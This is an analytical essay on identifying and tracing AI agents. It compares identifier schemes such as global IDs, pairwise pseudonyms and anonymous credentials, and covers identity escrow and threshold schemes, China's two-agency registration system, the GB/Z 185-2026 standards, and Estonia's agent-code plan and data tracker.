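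One way to judge a visibility requirement is to ask whether an agent that works only for its user could meet it. Such an agent could easily provide a signature that anyone can produce, but it may not be able to get a certificate that requires a costly audit or complete logs. Comet only partly fits this description of an agent. It helps shoppers get past Amazon's advertising, but it depends on Perplexity's servers and sends them images of the shopper's screen. Someone who uses an agent to escape one company's control may therefore come to depend on another company.

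Better information does not settle these conflicts either. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people harmed by agents may understand the harm and still lack the power to stop it. For example, travellers might read a report proving that their deployer favours certain hotels, but be unable to switch because airlines accept only that deployer's agents. Chan and colleagues therefore call for more public influence over AI development, a wider range of policy tools and better defences against harm.

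### What the proposed remedies give up

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to gain visibility with less concentration of power. One is to start with voluntary standards, so that deployers and services can find out where identifiers and logs are useful before any government requires them. Fraudsters will not adopt them voluntarily, so this approach gives up most of the visibility into malicious use, and statistics about agents would omit everyone who did not participate. A standard can also stop being voluntary in practice. Nobody has to use Web Bot Auth, but if most airlines refused unsigned requests, a company offering AI agents that book flights would have little choice but to use it.

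Free certification would help people who want to avoid the large deployers. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt as a model. This non-profit issues free, automatic certificates for secure web connections and helped make such connections common. With open-source software and a similar certifier for agents, a traveller could attach a valid identifier to an agent running at home.

Let's Encrypt can work cheaply because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not that the applicant is honest. Fraudsters could also get an equally cheap certificate for their agents. If the certifier also tested agents for security, its costs would rise, and so would its power over which agents qualify. It would need steady funding in either case. Even a perfect certificate would not oblige a service to accept the agent. Amazon could verify the certificate and still refuse. Changing that would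 take market rules like those Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose.

Another option is to require identifiers only where an agent could do serious damage, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, or only from businesses above a certain size. Most personal use would then fall outside the rules, and a holiday-booking site would have no legal reason to demand a certificate. The drawback is less information about harms in ordinary settings, such as scam calls or biased hiring by many small firms. A size limit would also exempt a small criminal group. Someone would also have to predict which services are dangerous, and a list drawn up in early 2026 might well have left out Hugging Face.

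A court or regulator could also treat people who run their own agents more leniently if they had used identifiers or kept logs. Under this approach, services would not have to refuse agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues point to US health-privacy law, which lets regulators consider compliance with data standards when they set fines, and to a 2023 US government proposal to protect companies from private lawsuits if they follow good cybersecurity practice.

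This keeps services open to small deployers and to people who run their own agents, but it gives up the chance to block a dangerous agent before it gets access. It also works only on people whom victims or regulators can find and who have something to lose. The form of the reward matters too, because a lower fine costs the victim nothing, whereas full protection from lawsuits could leave the victim to pay for the damage.

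For compute providers, Chan and colleagues suggest spreading custody of the logs among several parties and publishing more about what providers collect and what governments request. Shared custody would make it harder for one company to misuse the records but would probably slow urgent investigations. Publishing government requests would let people notice a rise in surveillance but would not give them or the providers any new right to refuse those requests.

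## Tracing an agent without revealing its user to everyone

Records of an agent's actions are most harmful to its user when they include the user's name or when someone can work it out. Some designers have therefore tried to make a person answerable for an agent while hiding that person's identity from the airlines, banks and shops the agent deals with. How well this works depends on what each of those businesses needs to know.

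### The software, its authority and its user

An airline that receives a booking request may want to know that an AI agent sent it, that the agent is allowed to spend up to €900, or that the agent acts for a particular traveller. Proving one of these facts doesn't prove the others. A Web Bot Auth signature shows which company's software sent the request, but not the spending limit or the traveller, and proof of the limit doesn't have to identify the traveller.

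Flanagan adds that engineers have not always been precise about whether an identifier stands for a program or for one running copy of it. The difference matters when tracing the cause of an error. If every copy of a travel-booking agent books the wrong month, the developer has probably made a mistake, but if only one copy does, its user may have mistyped the date.

The user's name matters most when someone has to pay for damage. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that one can watch an anonymous agent "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". Their July paper, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, is about a Chinese national system that they helped to build. Suppose a shop's logs contain every message with which an agent tricked a customer out of €3,000. The logs may prove the fraud without identifying anyone the customer can sue. A bad reputation for the agent might warn the next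 customer, but it wouldn't return the money, and any preventive checks have already failed. The customer can get compensation only if the agent can be traced to a legally responsible person.

This is right about lawsuits against users, but when a company such as OpenAI runs the agent, the victim already has a possible defendant. He and colleagues write about agents that people run on their own computers, phones or rented servers, where there is no deployer to sue. They also cite Chan's 2024 work as an example of visibility without attribution, which is a little unfair, since an agent card can name the user. They concede that attribution may lead to the wrong person, because a fraudster can pay someone else to register the agent.

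### Forty calls to eight services

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls in a month, five to each of eight services: an airline, a hotel, a bank, a pharmacy, a clinic, a job site, a grocer and a bookshop. Each service records the five calls it receives. The kind of identifier the agent uses determines what the services could learn by pooling their records.

With one global identifier, the agent shows every service the same code, so the services can join all 40 records into a single history that runs from the clinic to the job site. With pairwise pseudonyms, the agent shows each service a different code. The airline can still link the five calls it received, but it can't use the code to match them to the clinic's records, so pooling the records produces eight separate files of five. With one-time credentials, the code changes at every call, so even the airline can't tell that its five calls came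 from the same agent, and all 40 records stay separate.

Forty records make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A global identifier reveals that the same agent made both calls in every pair. Pairwise pseudonyms reveal this for 8 × (5 × 4 / 2) = 80 pairs, and one-time credentials reveal it for none.

Anonymous credentials are one way to achieve the last result. An issuer signs a statement such as "a verified person stands behind this agent". At each call, the agent's software computes a new mathematical proof that it holds such a signed statement, without showing the signature. The service can check the proof, but nobody can tell from two proofs whether they came from the same agent. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a well-known version in 2001. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI*, by researchers in Beijing, addresses the problem for agents on small networked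 devices, where ordinary authentication can expose an agent's location and let others link its sessions.

Services give something up in return for this privacy:

| Identifier | Bans | Reputation | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global identifier | All eight services can refuse the agent | Follows the agent everywhere | A victim can name the agent to any service or authority |
| Pairwise pseudonyms | Each service can ban the agent, but can't warn the others about it | Starts from nothing at each service | Someone must translate one service's code before an investigator can use another's records |
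| One-time credentials | No service recognises an agent it has banned | Cannot build up | Depends on someone being able to open a single proof |

Even if agents have global identifiers, a ban won't last if the user can register another agent. A pairwise pseudonym that stands for the person would solve this at each service, because the user's new agent would have the same pseudonym as the old one. The bookshop could then keep out a banned customer without knowing who they were. Alternatively, the issuer could cancel the credential, which works everywhere but gives the issuer power over whether the agent can operate at all.

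The content of a request can identify the user even when the agent's credentials are unlinkable. An airline needs the passenger's name, and a grocer needs a delivery address. If the agent uses the same card at a pharmacy and a bookshop, the card number links their records just as a global identifier would. He and his colleagues give the example of an agent that reveals a household by booking its appointments, which they say no identity system can prevent. Unlinkable credentials therefore protect users best when the request itself reveals little about them, as in a price search.

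### Who should be able to recover a name

Redress requires some route back to a person, and He and colleagues compare three.

With user-held credentials, such as the European Union's digital identity wallet, the user keeps the proof of identity and decides what to show. This approach leaves the state with the least power, but a fraudster can decline to show anything, and a user can hardly approve each disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. The wallet may also protect users less than its rules suggest. Under EU law, an issuer needs people's authorisation to track how they use their credentials, but He and colleagues point out that the planned formats reuse one issuer signature each time a credential is shown. An issuer that obtained a service's records could recognise the signature and trace it to the user.

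Under state escrow, a public authority can recover a user's name even if the user refuses to cooperate, but businesses never see it. Users have to trust the authority to recover names only when the law allows.

A cryptographic threshold scheme is also a form of identity escrow, but several parties must act together to open it. Suppose three of five bodies must agree before a name is revealed, say a court, a data-protection authority, an ombudsman, a consumer group and the police. In the best-known method, Adi Shamir's, a computer takes the secret key s, picks random numbers a and b, and gives each body a different point on the curve y = s + ax + bx², using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, but two points are compatible with every possible value of s, so two bodies acting alone learn nothing about it. More advanced versions let the bodies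 reveal one name without reassembling the key.

He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than the system they built, but they raise three practical objections. Five institutions would have to look after keys for a whole country, a legitimate investigation could stall if three of them were unavailable, and the state would probably appoint all five. The last objection is the most serious, because the scheme can guarantee that three institutions took part but not that any of them was independent.

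They prefer escrow when a user has more to fear from companies, and user-held credentials when the user has more to fear from the state. But if courts do not credibly constrain the authority that can recover names, they say "do not deploy escrow here", even when companies are the greater threat.

### China's division of knowledge between two agencies

The Chinese system splits information about an agent's user between two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, knows who the person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, which is under the national economic planning agency, can tell which agents belong to the same person without knowing that person's identity.

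Suppose Ms Li wants to register an agent. The center's app sends her to the ministry's identity service, which checks her identity, partly with a face scan. The service then sends the center confirmation that she is a real person and a pairwise pseudonym for her, say 7F3. Any other organisation would receive a different pseudonym. She only has to do this once.

Li then installs the center's software on her computer and links her agent to her registration. The agent keeps a private key, and the center issues a credential that ties the matching public key to her registration. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. When a shop asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to show that it belongs to a verified person, and the shop stores the result. The shop does not learn 7F3 or Li's name.

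If the agent defrauds the shop, a legal authority can compel the center to hand over the agent's code, 7F3, and then compel the ministry to look up which user it belongs to. Only the legal authority ever has both pieces of information needed to link the agent to its user.

The system hides Li's name from the eight services in the earlier example, but they all see the same public address for her agent. The pairwise pseudonym passes only between the ministry and the center. The services could therefore link all 40 records, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The content of those records might then identify Li. The services could not use the proofs to find her other agents, except for sub-agents that share the first agent's key.

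He and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Law and policy forbid improper tracing, but no technical barrier prevents it, and a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs into a record of the whole trace. The agencies do not notify the person they help to identify. Because 7F3 stays the same for all of Li's agents, the center can also link them into one profile.

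The center can also revoke Li's credentials, and any service that demands proof would then turn her agents away. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch". The center's rules allow it only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, but the paper doesn't specify which agencies qualify or how Li could appeal.

He and colleagues argue that no major jurisdiction allows untraceable payments and contracts at scale, so the choice is how to constrain tracing. Their design has clear advantages over a single identity database. The center holds information on agents and the ministry's service holds names, so a thief would have to break into both to link them. Shops have no names to leak or sell. Improper tracing would take two separate demands and could leave evidence at two agencies. They also stress that registration is voluntary under present law.

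This protects well against thieves, shops and a single corrupt official, but much less well against the state. Keeping evidence at two agencies deters abuse only if someone independent can demand to see both logs. He and colleagues also allow law-enforcement bodies to trace an agent. The police answer to the ministry that holds the names, so in a police investigation the State Information Center might be the only real obstacle.

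Whether Chinese courts constrain the authorities is therefore the decisive question. He and colleagues decline to answer it, saying it needs a legal analysis beyond their expertise. They also have an interest in the answer. The lead author founded and runs a company that owns part of the joint venture operating the system, and the other authors work for state bodies, including the center and CNNIC.

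Registration may also become less voluntary than claimed. The system depends on the ministry's identity service, which is itself voluntary. *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), from the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, reports that 40 million people had enrolled in the service by July 2026, and that eight laws, regulations or policy documents had mentioned it or encouraged its use over the previous year. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) reports that digital-rights activists criticised the service when it began for increasing government control. For agents, the pressure to register would come mostly from banks and shops that demand proof, much as it could with Web Bot Auth.

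### The planned launch and the GB/Z 185-2026 standards

He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. They also intended to publish how often authorities had used the tracing power, as a number or a range, but set no date. By early December, neither the launch nor the publication appeared to have happened. They note that a count of zero could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone uses it.

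China has several other agent-identity projects that are easy to mistake for this one. In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that identifies agents through internet domain names and digital certificates, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). On 4 November, organisers of a forum in Wuzhen announced a platform for registering agents' identities. The Science and Technology Daily report, *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), does not name the platform's operator, so it is not enough to show that He and colleagues' system has launched.

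GB/Z 185-2026 is a series of seven national guidance documents on how agents from different companies should identify, find and work with one another. The system from He and colleagues, by contrast, is a particular service, whose main feature is that two agencies each hold half of the link to a person. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider under the GB/Z standards verifies an agent and gives it a unique, traceable code, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Providers had issued more than 2,000 of these codes by 23 July, as Yicai reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

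The standards are guidance for now, but the national standards agency plans to make the identity-code part mandatory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. This would not force anyone to use the two-agency system, but people might no longer be able to run an agent without an official identifier. He and colleagues say that their assessment would have to be redone if the law made registration with their system compulsory.

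### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed digital identities for AI agents acting for people, companies or other organisations. Under the plan, described in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), users could let an agent only view data, or only make payments up to a set amount, instead of giving it all of their own rights. The agent's actions would also be auditable.

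By October the plan had shrunk considerably. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft under which people could choose to register an "agent code" that distinguishes their agent's actions from their own. Companies could not register agents at first, and each individual could register only one. Authorities could check a shared register to see whose agent had acted. This is simpler than the Chinese system but protects the user less from the state, because a single lookup would reveal the user's name. If the agent had to show the same code to every service, the services could also link all of its calls.

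The main criticism so far has been about security. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments that called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign its actions, comparable to an Estonian identity card. Without these, a widely trusted agent could become the weakest point in the system.

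This objection also matters for attribution. The register would link an agent to a person, but without a secure signature it might be hard to prove that the agent, and not an impostor using its code, had taken the harmful action. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That aim is more modest than the June plan's, but it would still be necessary to know who really used the code.

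*Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that no ministry had endorsed the draft by the October deadline, but the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act if parliament passes it.

### Estonia's data tracker and the police

A register that authorities can search so easily needs a check on who searches it. Estonia already has one for some of its other databases, a data tracker that has been available since 2017 and shows people which state bodies have looked up their information. It has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). It covers only 22 databases so far, and agencies generally take part by choice.

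In October 2026 the government enforced a requirement to use it. Investigators had automated access to bank data through an "enforcement register", on condition that from 1 October people could see searches of their accounts. The Police and Border Guard Board and the Internal Security Service missed the deadline because their software was not ready. On 22 October the justice ministry asked for both agencies' access to be cut off immediately, as Daily Baltic reported in *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The tax authority and bailiffs had connected in time and kept their access.

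This is only one case, and the agencies' fault was late software, not improper searches. Still, it shows that one part of a state can restrain another, as He and colleagues' design requires. In Estonia, the condition had a deadline, a ministry could cut off access, and the public could find out that it had. Li would have no comparable way to learn that someone had traced her agent.

In November the Estonian government approved further changes to the Public Information Act that would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those used by the police and the Internal Security Service. If the agent register were among them, users could see who had looked up their code. They might still have to wait, because under the proposal people learn of surveillance only after proceedings end.
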